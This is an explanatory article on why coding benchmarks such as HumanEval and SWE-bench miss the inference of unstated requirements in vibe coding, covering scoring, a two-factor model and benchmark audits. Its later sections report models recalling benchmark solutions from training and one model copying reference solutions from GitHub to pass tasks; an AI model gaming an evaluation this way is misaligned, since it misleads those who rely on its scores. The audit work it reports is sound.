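# Why code benchmarks such as HumanEval and SWE-bench miss specification inference in vibe coding

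## Code benchmarks, vibe coding and specification inference

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading. A language model reads a description of each task and writes code, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the model has not seen. Two such benchmarks, HumanEval (2021) and SWE-bench (2023), became standard measures of how well models program.

HumanEval and SWE-bench both start from a description that somebody has already written. People who build software by talking to an AI model often type only a sentence or two, try the result and ask for changes. This practice, called vibe coding, leaves the model to fill in whatever the person did not mention. A specification is the full set of behaviours and constraints that software must satisfy to count as correct. Specification inference means working out the intended specification from an incomplete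 request, using context, convention or questions.

### HumanEval

Researchers at OpenAI built HumanEval to test Codex, a model they had trained on public Python code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark, which has 164 Python problems, some comparable to simple programming interview questions. The team wrote every problem by hand because Codex had learned from a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises.

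Each task gives the model the opening of a function, and the model writes the rest. The opening consists of a signature, which names the function and its inputs, and a docstring, which describes the function in ordinary language, usually with a few examples. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per task, then run the finished function on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

One task, `longest`, is to write a function that returns the longest string in a list. The docstring specifies that the function must return the first one if several strings tie for longest, and `None` if the list is empty. It also includes three examples, one of which is a tie.

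Other docstrings in the set are just as careful. The one for `closest_integer` includes a rule for numbers exactly halfway between two integers (round away from zero) and a note that applies it to 14.5 and −14.5. The one for `multiply` includes an instruction to assume the input is always valid, so the programmer doesn't need to handle invalid input.

Earlier evaluations often compared the text of a model's code with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that very different programs can do the same job. In their own samples, incorrect programs often got higher text-similarity scores than correct ones. Running the code avoids that problem and resembles how many programmers judge each other's work.

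The score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all its tests. To estimate it, the researchers draw n attempts from the model, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. They then average over all the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random without replacement from the n, all fail. The paper includes eight attempts by Codex at `longest`, of which three are correct, so n = 8 and c = 3. For a single attempt, the formula gives 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. For two attempts, 10 of the 28 possible pairs contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64. Squaring the failure rate instead gives 1 − (5/8)², or about 0.61, and Chen and colleagues show that this method consistently gives too low an estimate. In their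 main experiments, they drew 200 attempts per task. People usually quote pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, which was 28.8% for the largest Codex model in 2021.

### SWE-bench

HumanEval's problems are self-contained, and most need only a few lines of code. Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs, and Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test that kind of work. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded any candidate that failed to install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

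For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix. It must find the code to change and produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. Issues average 195 words, and repositories average 438,000 lines of code. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the login code queries the database even when there is no username. The developers fixed this with a two-line check that returns early.

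The developers' own patch, the gold patch, serves as the reference solution, but the model's patch need not look like it. To grade an answer, a program restores the old repository, adds the tests from the developers' pull request, applies the model's patch and runs everything. Two groups of tests count:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check whether the patch resolves the issue. The median task has one.
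- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the patch has not broken something else. The median task has 51.

A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test that fails to run counts as a failure. The benchmark's score, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks solved.

Jimenez and colleagues recognized that tests borrowed from the developers' change may call a function by a name that the developers invented while fixing the issue and that nobody could guess from its text. They therefore dropped tasks whose error logs pointed to missing names, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that some cases got through.

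The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on that set was 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped reporting results on it, citing faulty tests and contamination, which is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed". Leading models solve nearly all of HumanEval, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

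### Vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the full post on his blog (Willison, 2025). Karpathy described dictating requests to a coding tool, accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back in without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He wanted to "forget that the code even exists", and thought this approach good enough for "throwaway weekend projects".

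The meaning broadened almost at once. By March, Willison (2025) was complaining in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people used the term for any programming with AI help. He wanted to reserve it for building software with a language model without reviewing the code. Dictionaries mostly adopted the broader meaning. Collins made it the word of the year for 2025, and *'Vibe coding' named Word of the Year by Collins Dictionary* (Mouriquand, 2025) reports that its definition covers any use of AI, prompted in natural language, to help write computer code. That definition does not require the code to go unreviewed. The entry in Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) falls between the two meanings, emphasizing what the program should do rather than the details of the code.

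Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, still holds to the strict sense. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, uses "agentic programming" for the work of people who let a model write all their code but review it and care about its structure. He concedes that many people now call both things vibe coding. The practices themselves have also drifted together. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admits with some discomfort that he no longer reviews every line his coding agents write, even for software that other people will depend on. (A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps.)

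In the strict sense and most of the looser usage, a person describes the software in ordinary language to an AI model and judges the result by its behaviour, often without reading the code. For specification inference, the judging matters as much as the describing. A programmer who reads the code for `longest` can quickly see how it handles a tie, but someone who only tries the program out won't learn this until a tie comes up, perhaps weeks later, and may not recognise it as a fault. Fowler makes the general point that users may not notice errors in such software.

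### From a full description to a one-line request

The BBC's *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins Dictionary* gives "make me a program that schedules my weekly meals" as an example of what a vibe coder might type. This request leaves almost everything open, including how many people are eating, what they won't eat, and whether one day's leftovers can be the next day's lunch. A smaller request is easier to analyze. Suppose someone building a website for a running club types "write a function that finds the longest name in the list". This is how a user might phrase HumanEval's `longest` task.

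| Choice | HumanEval's description | Reasonable readings of the one-line request |
|---|---|---|
| The list is empty | Return `None` | Return `None`, return empty text, or show an error |
| Several names tie | Return the first | Return the first, the last, or all of them |
| Order, if several names come back | Does not arise, since the function returns one string | The order of the list, or alphabetical |
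| An entry is not text | The signature restricts the input to strings | Skip it, convert it to text, or stop with an error |

Five of Codex's eight attempts at `longest` failed. One sorts the strings by length and returns the last one, which is wrong only when strings tie for longest. Two others crash on an empty list but are otherwise correct. All three break rules that are stated in the docstring but not in the one-line request. A club secretary whose list of names is never empty, and who does not care which of two equally long names comes back, could use six of the eight programs, but the benchmark accepts only three.

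Correct attempts can also be lucky. Two of the three rely on Python's built-in `max` function, which returns the first of several equal items, so a programmer who had never thought about ties could write the same line and pass.

A request is underspecified if it leaves open at least one choice that affects whether the result is accepted. An implicit requirement is one that the request does not state but that the user or the tests enforce. In 2021, in an appendix on harder kinds of evaluation, Chen and colleagues observed that a model given a vaguer, higher-level request must derive a set of lower-level specifications before it can write the code, and that many existing measures used tightly specified problems.

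"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also describes an experiment in which the researchers trained a version of Codex to write docstrings from code. They graded the results by hand, accepting a docstring only if it described the code accurately and uniquely. About 20% of single attempts passed. One of the most common faults was a missing detail, such as a rule that the answer must have two decimal places. That model is long obsolete, but the grading standard is still useful because a description that leaves out the decimal places can read well and still fit several different programs.

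### Three kinds of omission

How a model should handle a gap in a request depends on where the answer can be found and whether the user cares about it.

A model can recover some omitted details from context. One of the requests in Karpathy's post was to "decrease the padding on the sidebar by half". He did not need to give the current width, because it was already in his code. The running club's site may already have a function that finds the longest race name and returns the first in a tie, and a model that reads the project can handle ties the same way. Convention fills other gaps. Willison lists security, accessibility and performance among the things professional developers must weigh, and notes that requirements can be "both explicit and implied". A club secretary may mention none of these and still expect members' phone numbers to be hidden from strangers.

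The model can resolve other omissions only by asking the user. Suppose the club gives a joke prize each year to the member with the longest name. If two members tie, they might share the prize, or it might go to whoever joined first. Neither the code nor convention settles this, so a model that guesses could be right only by chance. The user could answer the question in a few words.

Other omissions don't matter to the user. If the site needs the longest name only to set a column's width, any of the tied names will do. Most details inside the function don't matter either, such as whether it sorts the list or steps through it one name at a time. In these cases the model should make a sensible choice without asking, since a question would waste the user's time.

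In all three versions of the club's website, the request has no rule for ties. The wording of a request therefore cannot show which kind of omission it contains. A model has to work that out from the project and the user's goal before it can tell whether to look further, ask the user or make the choice itself.

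## Why grading by tests requires a supplied specification

Suppose the running club wants the first name in a tie, and a hidden test checks this with a list containing a tie. Given only the one-line request, a model writes a function that returns the last of the tied names, and the test fails. The same failure would occur whether the model tried to return the first name and made a coding mistake, or chose the last name and coded that choice correctly.

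If the hidden tests accept every behaviour that a request allows, any program that meets the request will pass, so a failure is evidence of bad coding. If the tests reject some of those behaviours, a well-written program can fail because the model interpreted the request differently from the test writer. Benchmark designers want to rule that out, so they add detail to the request until the tests accept everything it allows. The rule for ties in HumanEval's docstring is an example of such detail.

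In *Good Benchmarks* (2026), Ivan Bercovich, who helped build the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, offers a practical version of this condition. He imagines two experts who each write a checking program from the same description. If the description is good enough, any solution that passes one expert's checks will also pass the other's.

Careful authors still leave gaps, because they know what they meant. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the behaviour an author thinks is implied from the part of it a reader could infer. They looked for this gap in DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. One task requires an `is_following_end` flag in a scrolling text display but doesn't define it. The flag could mean only that the view is at the end, or also that it will follow new text, and the two meanings differ when automatic scrolling is off.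 A single sentence in the prompt would have settled which was meant. The reference solution uses the second meaning, while all 30 attempts the team audited used the first. No hidden test covered the difference, so no attempt lost marks for it, but the team found at least one such gap in 29 of the 113 prompts.

### A two-factor model

Treat success as two steps. The model reads the request as the user meant it, with probability r, and then codes that reading correctly, with probability c. Its chance of passing is

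$$P = r \times c$$

A full specification sets r to 1, so the score is simply c. Here are two invented models:

| | Reads correctly (r) | Codes correctly (c) | Score with a full specification | Score with an incomplete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Model A leads by ten points on the benchmark and trails by ten for somebody who types one-line requests.

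The same arithmetic explains why designers prefer the full specification. Out of 100 incomplete requests, Model A fails 46, with 40 misreadings and 6 coding errors. Model B fails 36, with 20 misreadings and 16 coding errors. The tests show only the totals. A full specification fixes r at 1, so every failure is a coding error and the score measures only coding.

Model B ranks above Model A when the ratio of B's reading score to A's is larger than the ratio of A's coding score to B's. In the example, these ratios are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. When both models score near the top of a benchmark, the coding ratio is close to 1, so a small difference in reading can reverse their order. For example, a model that scores 97% with full specifications and reads 70% of incomplete requests correctly would rank below one that scores 95% and reads 72% correctly.

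Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* from paid freelance jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 75% of them when it had the complete requirements, 49% when it could first question a simulated client, and 6% when it had only the client's opening request and the project files. If 0.75 is the model's c, its r was about 0.65 with questions and 0.08 without. The low figure shouldn't be read as a measure of insight, because some of the missing details concerned how to start the program and format its output, which can be impossible to guess.

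### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a misread request always leads to a failure. In practice, code written for the wrong reading sometimes passes anyway, much as some of Codex's attempts at `longest` may have passed by luck. If m is the chance of this, the formula becomes

$$P = rc + (1 - r)m$$

When m is 0.5, Models A and B both score 0.74, and at higher values of m, Model A scores higher again. Li and colleagues measured something close to m by asking agents about individual requirements in a separate run. Depending on the model, the code passed the tests for 34% to 68% of the requirements that the agent had explained wrongly. That range includes 0.5, but a task has about five requirements and the code must pass the tests for all of them, so m for a whole task is probably lower.

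A wrong explanation is also weak evidence that a model misread the problem. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to turn programming problems into formal specifications, which are precise enough for a computer to check. The researchers could check its Python code for 187 of the problems it specified incorrectly, and that code solved 153 of them (82%).

Model A's chance of passing at least once in several attempts also depends on whether its reading of the request varies between them. If it reads the request afresh each time, its chance in two attempts is 1 − 0.46², or 0.79. If it reads the request the same way every time, the chance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1²), or 0.59, and more attempts cannot raise it above 0.6. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reports that models often settle on one reading across all their samples, so the lower figure is often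 more realistic.

A coding agent doesn't really read and code in separate steps either, since it can revise its interpretation as it explores the project. When Khatib, Mathews and colleagues removed information from bug reports in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (2026), a Qwen model searched more of the code, while a Gemma model settled early on a plausible interpretation.

### Four ways to repair a task

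If a request allows programs that the tests would reject, the benchmark designer can delete the task, add the missing requirements to the request, change the tests to accept several readings, or give the agent something to consult to find out which program the user wants.

The simplest repair is to delete unfair tasks, as OpenAI did to make SWE-bench Verified. Deletion removes unfair failures without changing the other tasks, but it makes the benchmark less like ordinary use because those left have unusually complete descriptions. Yao and colleagues point out that deletion also doesn't address incorrect solutions that pass the tests.

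Adding the missing requirements to a task lets a benchmark keep the task and makes failures easier to interpret. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, does this with lists of requirements. But the added text may also give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measures this effect on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose hidden tests depend on names that the agent can't know. DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 10.3% of them with no hints and 29.4% when given the names, locations and signatures that the tests rely on. The rate rose to 72.1% when it was also given descriptions of behaviour that another model had written after seeing the reference solution.

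One of these tasks asks for a function that detects the computer's language settings. The short hint gives the function's name, its file and its inputs. The full hint is thirteen times as long and includes the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. These details include part of the solution as well as the specification, so the jump to 72.1% reflects both a higher r and a higher c. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because each figure comes from one run per task, and in a second comparison, with the hints laid out differently, the descriptions gave DeepSeek no advantage.

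Accepting several readings avoids both problems. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) does this for database questions by pairing each ambiguous question with a correct query for every interpretation. The method takes more work as the choices multiply. The club's request already has 36 combinations, with three ways to handle an empty list, four to handle a tie and three to handle an entry that is not text. *ARCS* (2026) criticizes the existing database benchmarks for having at most one ambiguity per question, with two or three readings.

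If every reading passes, a model that picks one at random scores as well as one that works out what the user wants, so the score again measures only c. A benchmark can avoid this by requiring the model to list all the readings, but that tests whether the model notices an ambiguity, and a user still wants one program. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues for basing correctness on independent specifications of behaviour instead of a single reference solution. This would help with arbitrary names and structures, but someone must still decide what the behaviour should be.

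Of the four repairs, only giving the agent something to consult keeps r in the score. The source might be the project's own code, a simulated user or, as in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a working program. In that benchmark, the agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original any number of times, so it can in principle discover any behaviour that the hidden tests check. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully reproduced any of the 200 programs.

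An answer that exists may still be impractical to find. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* describes a task whose tests cover two subcommands that the supplied documentation doesn't mention, so an agent would have no reason to try them. Yang and colleagues had reported that their own audit found no such tests. Even with better documentation, ProgramBench would differ from vibe coding, because a person asking for a new program has no finished version for the model to copy.

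Even when agents have a good source to consult, the final score is r × c, so a designer who wants to know why they fail has to measure reading separately. Li and colleagues measure it with questions about requirements. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) has the model write a formal specification as well as the code, then scores whether the specification covers the requirements, whether the code satisfies the specification, and how often both are true.

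### Gabor's case for leaving requirements out

Jonathan Gabor (2026), in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, argues that benchmark designers who specify every requirement remove something they should measure. Gabor asked GPT-5 mini to build a minimal clone of Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. The clone passed some simple hidden tests, but Gabor found four problems on closer inspection. Two broke explicit instructions about the `checkout` and `diff` commands, and extra tests could easily catch them. A third looked like a defensible design choice.

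The remaining problem was that the program could commit and modify files outside the repository it was supposed to manage, and the instructions had no rule against this. A test for it would be a wide test, meaning one that checks behaviour not specified in the task description, and Gabor admits that he would mark it as unfair in an audit. The standard remedy is to add the rule to the instructions. Gabor objects that if designers do this for every side effect and edge case, the task measures only how well a model follows and implements instructions. An agent meant to replace a developer would have to think of these details itself.

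Gabor then tried GPT-5.2-codex, a stronger model, with an updated set of tests. It did better on average, but 75% of its runs still allowed changes to files outside the repository. The percentage is only an illustration, since it comes from a handful of runs on one task, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Gabor suggests leaving out requirements that would be obvious to a human developer and seeing which ones agents miss.

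### The fairness reply

Bercovich wants tasks to leave nothing ambiguous to guesswork, and complains that many authors start with a prompt that works and delete words until models fail. He suggests checking a disputed omission by putting the detail back. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent knew a one-sentence fact. Gabor's task might fail that check, since a rule against touching outside files is easy to follow once somebody has mentioned it. But Gabor is interested in whether the agent can think of the rule itself, so the easy fix doesn't show that the omission was a poor test.

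Isolating one skill is also a sound way to measure it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and content validity as whether its tasks represent all the important aspects of that thing. HumanEval can do well on both as a test of coding from a complete description, but it has poor content validity as a test of building software from one-line requests, however accurate its grading. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) recommends interpreting scores in terms of the specific capabilities the tasks exercise. A benchmark that measures only c is fine when interpreted this way, but a ranking by c is not necessarily a ranking by r × c.

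### How far the three kinds of omission settle the dispute

If the user doesn't care about a detail, no test should check it, and both sides would agree. If only the user knows the answer, the fairness reply is correct unless the agent can ask somebody. Gabor's proposal doesn't cover such private preferences, because they aren't obvious to a human developer either.

The two sides also nearly agree about details that the project's own code can settle. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) insists that failures should reflect genuine limits of the model, but it still distinguishes true underspecification from ambiguity that an engineer could resolve by studying nearby code. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) forbids difficulty that comes from withheld information but allows unwritten conventions that an agent can discover in the repository. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026)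 deliberately leaves gaps for the agent to fill from the files it has. Outside coding, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 scenarios around unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring, and the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* uses a language model to judge whether a missing detail is stated in the issue, findable in the repository, constrained by convention or freely chosen by the author. The model correctly identified whether a name already existed in the repository for only 18 of 31 sampled names, but it got all 31 right when the researchers gave it search results.

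People still disagree about which requirements a specification can leave to convention. Git refuses to add files from outside a repository, which supports Gabor's view that a clone should do the same. But a commenter on Gabor's post thought that a reasonable developer might leave the check out of a first version, and that models would do better if told the code was for a large business. Bercovich wants complete descriptions, but he also expects agents to share an experienced engineer's assumptions. He recalls an AI reviewer that called a task underspecified because a test assumed people are less than three metres tall. When a task's author defends an omission as standard in the field, Bercovich asks for an authoritative source.

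Yao and colleagues blame the prompt when most of the models that pass a task fail to meet an unstated requirement. They acknowledge that models may skip a requirement that is clear, which is a serious drawback for Gabor's purpose. GPT-5.2-codex missed the repository check in three runs out of four, and if most other models did too, the rule would classify the check as ambiguous and count no model as wrong for missing it. The method is therefore less likely to detect a blind spot the more models share it. It would be better to give experienced developers the same bare request and count how many add the check, but neither Gabor nor Yao and colleagues did this.

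## Audits of SWE-bench and its successors

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review in which 93 experienced Python developers assessed whether the issues in 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks contained enough information for a fair test. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then reviewed each task separately. Each gave one score from 0 to 3 for how underspecified the issue was, and another for how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions.

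A score of 2 or 3 from any one of the three annotators disqualified a task. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issues and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these problems or other major faults. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, and says the filter was probably "overzealous".

The two percentages add up to far more than 68.3%, so at least 31.1% of the tasks had both faults. The overlap makes sense because one missing sentence can make an issue look vague and its test look unfair.

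### A warning that nobody asked for

One of the rejected tasks, scikit-learn-14520, comes from a popular machine-learning library. A user reported that a text-processing tool accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer could reasonably make the option work, remove it or explain it in the documentation. The maintainers decided to phase it out. Their test checks that using `copy` triggers a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed, and that the warning matches a particular two-sentence message, including the version numbers. The maintainers settled on that message in a discussion that the agent cannot see.

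The issue doesn't specify whether to make `copy` work or issue a warning, nor does it give the warning's exact wording, which matters to hardly anyone. The choice between the two matters to users, because someone who wanted `copy` to work would not be satisfied with a warning, and an agent could have asked about it.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives the example of django-15869, a request to deprecate the template filter `length_is` in favour of `length`. The developer's intention is clear and only the wording of the warning is missing, but the test requires an exact message, and human reviewers judged the test inadequate for that reason. A benchmark can delete this task without measuring specification inference any less. Deleting the scikit-learn task, however, removes a real question about what the user wanted, along with a test that could not have graded the answer fairly.

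OpenAI kept tasks with scores of 0 or 1, so some room for inference remains. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes a later collection of tasks, includes a similar four-level scale with the same wording for level 0. Level 1 is for issues with "some blanks to fill in" but a sensible interpretation. Level 2 is for vague issues with room for ambiguity, and the running club's one-line request would probably have scored 2. If OpenAI's reviewers worked from the same definitions, SWE-bench Verified keeps tasks whose gaps a competent reader can fill and drops those that competent readers might interpret differently.

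The share of issues judged to lack essential information depends heavily on who is judging. *Agentless* (2024) put it at 10.0% for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection. This is lower than OpenAI's figure partly because the tasks are easier, but also because OpenAI's rule gave each of three reviewers a veto. *Agentless* also found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact patch and another 9.7% listed the exact steps to the solution.

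GPT-4o, a 2024 model, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of its filtered subset, SWE-bench Verified. To check whether the score rose only because the remaining tasks were easier, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a developer would need to solve them. Scores rose within the groups, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks. But reviewers estimated these times assuming that each task had no problems, so the estimates largely leave out the effort of working out what a vague issue means. Scores would also have risen within the groups if the filter had removed tasks that were solvable but hard to interpret.

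### Strict and wide tests in SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six percentage points in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Overly strict tests affected 35.5%, wide tests, which check for behavior the task description doesn't mention, affected 18.8%, and 5.1% had other problems.

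Pylint-4551 is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to show Python's type hints, which the tool ignores. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a new helper function from the developers' fix that the issue doesn't mention. An agent can get the diagrams right and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any of them.

The tests in sympy-18199 are wide for a different reason. The developers used one pull request to fix three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of these issues, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

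OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. That 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in the whole set. They showed two language models the issue and the tests for each task, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. Both models answered no for 23% of the tasks. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, the method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

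In the SWE-bench task django-16667, a date field crashes when a user submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return the text "0-0-0". Returning the user's input would also stop the crash, and the field already does this with other invalid dates, so an agent that followed the existing code's convention would fail the test.

To check their flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the disputed requirements and then reran 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading submissions, of which 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. The difference is good evidence that many flagged tests reject working code. It is weaker evidence about how many points each agent deserves, because a patch may contain an error that the looser test no longer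 checks for. The judges also had no access to the repositories, so they may have flagged some details that an agent could find in nearby code.

### Recall as a substitute for inference

The 30 leading submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. An agent that passes a flagged task has guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the repository or recalled it from training, as Aggarwal and Hu point out, but the test results don't show which.

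OpenAI first noticed signs of recall when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In django-14725, the tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Because the model could recall the developers' later change, it didn't need to work out what the issue required.

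OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced gold patches or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. For the Django task in which the login code queries the database without a username, GPT-5.2 was given the task's identifier and a fragment of the issue. It named the right class and method and supplied the early return that fixes the problem. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened, so the results show that every model tested was contaminated but not how much contamination raised scores.

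In the two-factor model, recall raises r for tasks a language model has seen but doesn't help it interpret other requests. If the language model remembers the patch itself, c also rises. Recall doesn't help someone who asks for a program to schedule weekly meals, because no training data includes what their family won't eat.

Recall can be harder to distinguish from expertise than it is in this example. An experienced Django developer also remembers the project's naming conventions and how its warnings are usually phrased, and applying that knowledge to a new problem is a normal way to fill a gap in the specification. The name `edit_only` is different because Django's developers could have chosen many others, and a reader of the issue had little basis for preferring theirs. For future work, Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for such details with and without the repository, and comparing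 models released at different times.

### Requirements and interfaces in SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to reduce both contamination and unfair failures. Working at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, they collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and published 731 of them. They bought private code from startups and otherwise chose public projects whose licences discourage commercial developers from training on them. Each task description has up to three parts:

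- The problem statement resembles a SWE-bench issue. The team wrote it from the original issue, commits and pull request, filling in missing information where necessary.
- The requirements describe behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for a particular error message in a log, for example, a requirement gives the exact message.
- The interface gives the names, inputs and locations of any new functions or classes that the tests use.

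One task is to make Open Library, an online catalogue of books, consult Google Books when its usual sources have no record. The problem statement runs to several paragraphs, including a section on how to recognise success, and is followed by eight requirements. One requirement gives the name of a function to write, `stage_from_google_books`. Another is to add new source identifiers to a record's existing ones instead of replacing them. Nobody could be expected to guess the function's name, but a careful developer might well realise that replacing the old identifiers would lose information. Because both are listed, the agent doesn't have to work out either.

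Deng and colleagues state that they evaluate how well models implement a change after receiving significant details, "rather than their ability to resolve ambiguity". They acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified and call the setting without requirements "potentially interesting".

Their analysis includes one experiment in that setting. With only the problem statement, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Both models lost about two thirds of their score, and GPT-5's lead shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2, a difference of one or two tasks.

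Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to the tests, which accept a narrow range of solutions and so reject valid ones when agents have more freedom. This must explain part of it, since an agent that gives `stage_from_google_books` another name will fail however well its code works. But an agent that replaces the old identifiers will also fail, and it will have misjudged what the catalogue needs. The experiment measures only the combined loss, so separating the two causes would require reading the failed patches. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with their expectation that agents can solve each task from the problem statement alone.

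The 8% scores also do not estimate how well these models would handle a vibe coder's request, because the problem statements are much more detailed than a typical one-line request and the tests are much stricter than most users would be.

### Faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July. An automatic filter had examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task inside its repository and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both figures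 could be too low.

The main faults included overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, which Deng and colleagues had written the requirements to prevent. Other tasks had misleading prompts or tests that covered too little of the request. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the description calls for one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent would have to disobey the description to pass.

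An independent reviewer of the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Much of the difference from OpenAI's higher estimate arises because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests check too little, which are easy to pass. Without the tasks for which this was the main complaint, OpenAI's totals fall to 23.3% for the agents' review and 24.7% for the engineers', close to the top of the independent range. Another independent check, of 100 random tasks, found that the requirements often went well beyond what the tests needed and described details of the gold patch that no test checked. The requirements could therefore reveal too much about one part of a task and omit something essential about another.

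Scores on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers had faulted some of these tasks for strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. An agent that failed all of those tasks could score at most 75.3%, so some agents must have passed some of them. Good inference could explain this, but so could copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the team blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

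Dan and colleagues, who include one of the original benchmark's lead authors, also repaired the tasks. They had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the work and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or the test environment, which have little to do with specifications. In 141 tasks, or 19% of the full set, the tests relied on something the instructions didn't state. The team repaired 119 of these, mostly by adding a short statement of a value, an ordering or a name. They discarded the other 22 because the tests checked how the gold patch happened to be written, and stating that would have given away the solution.

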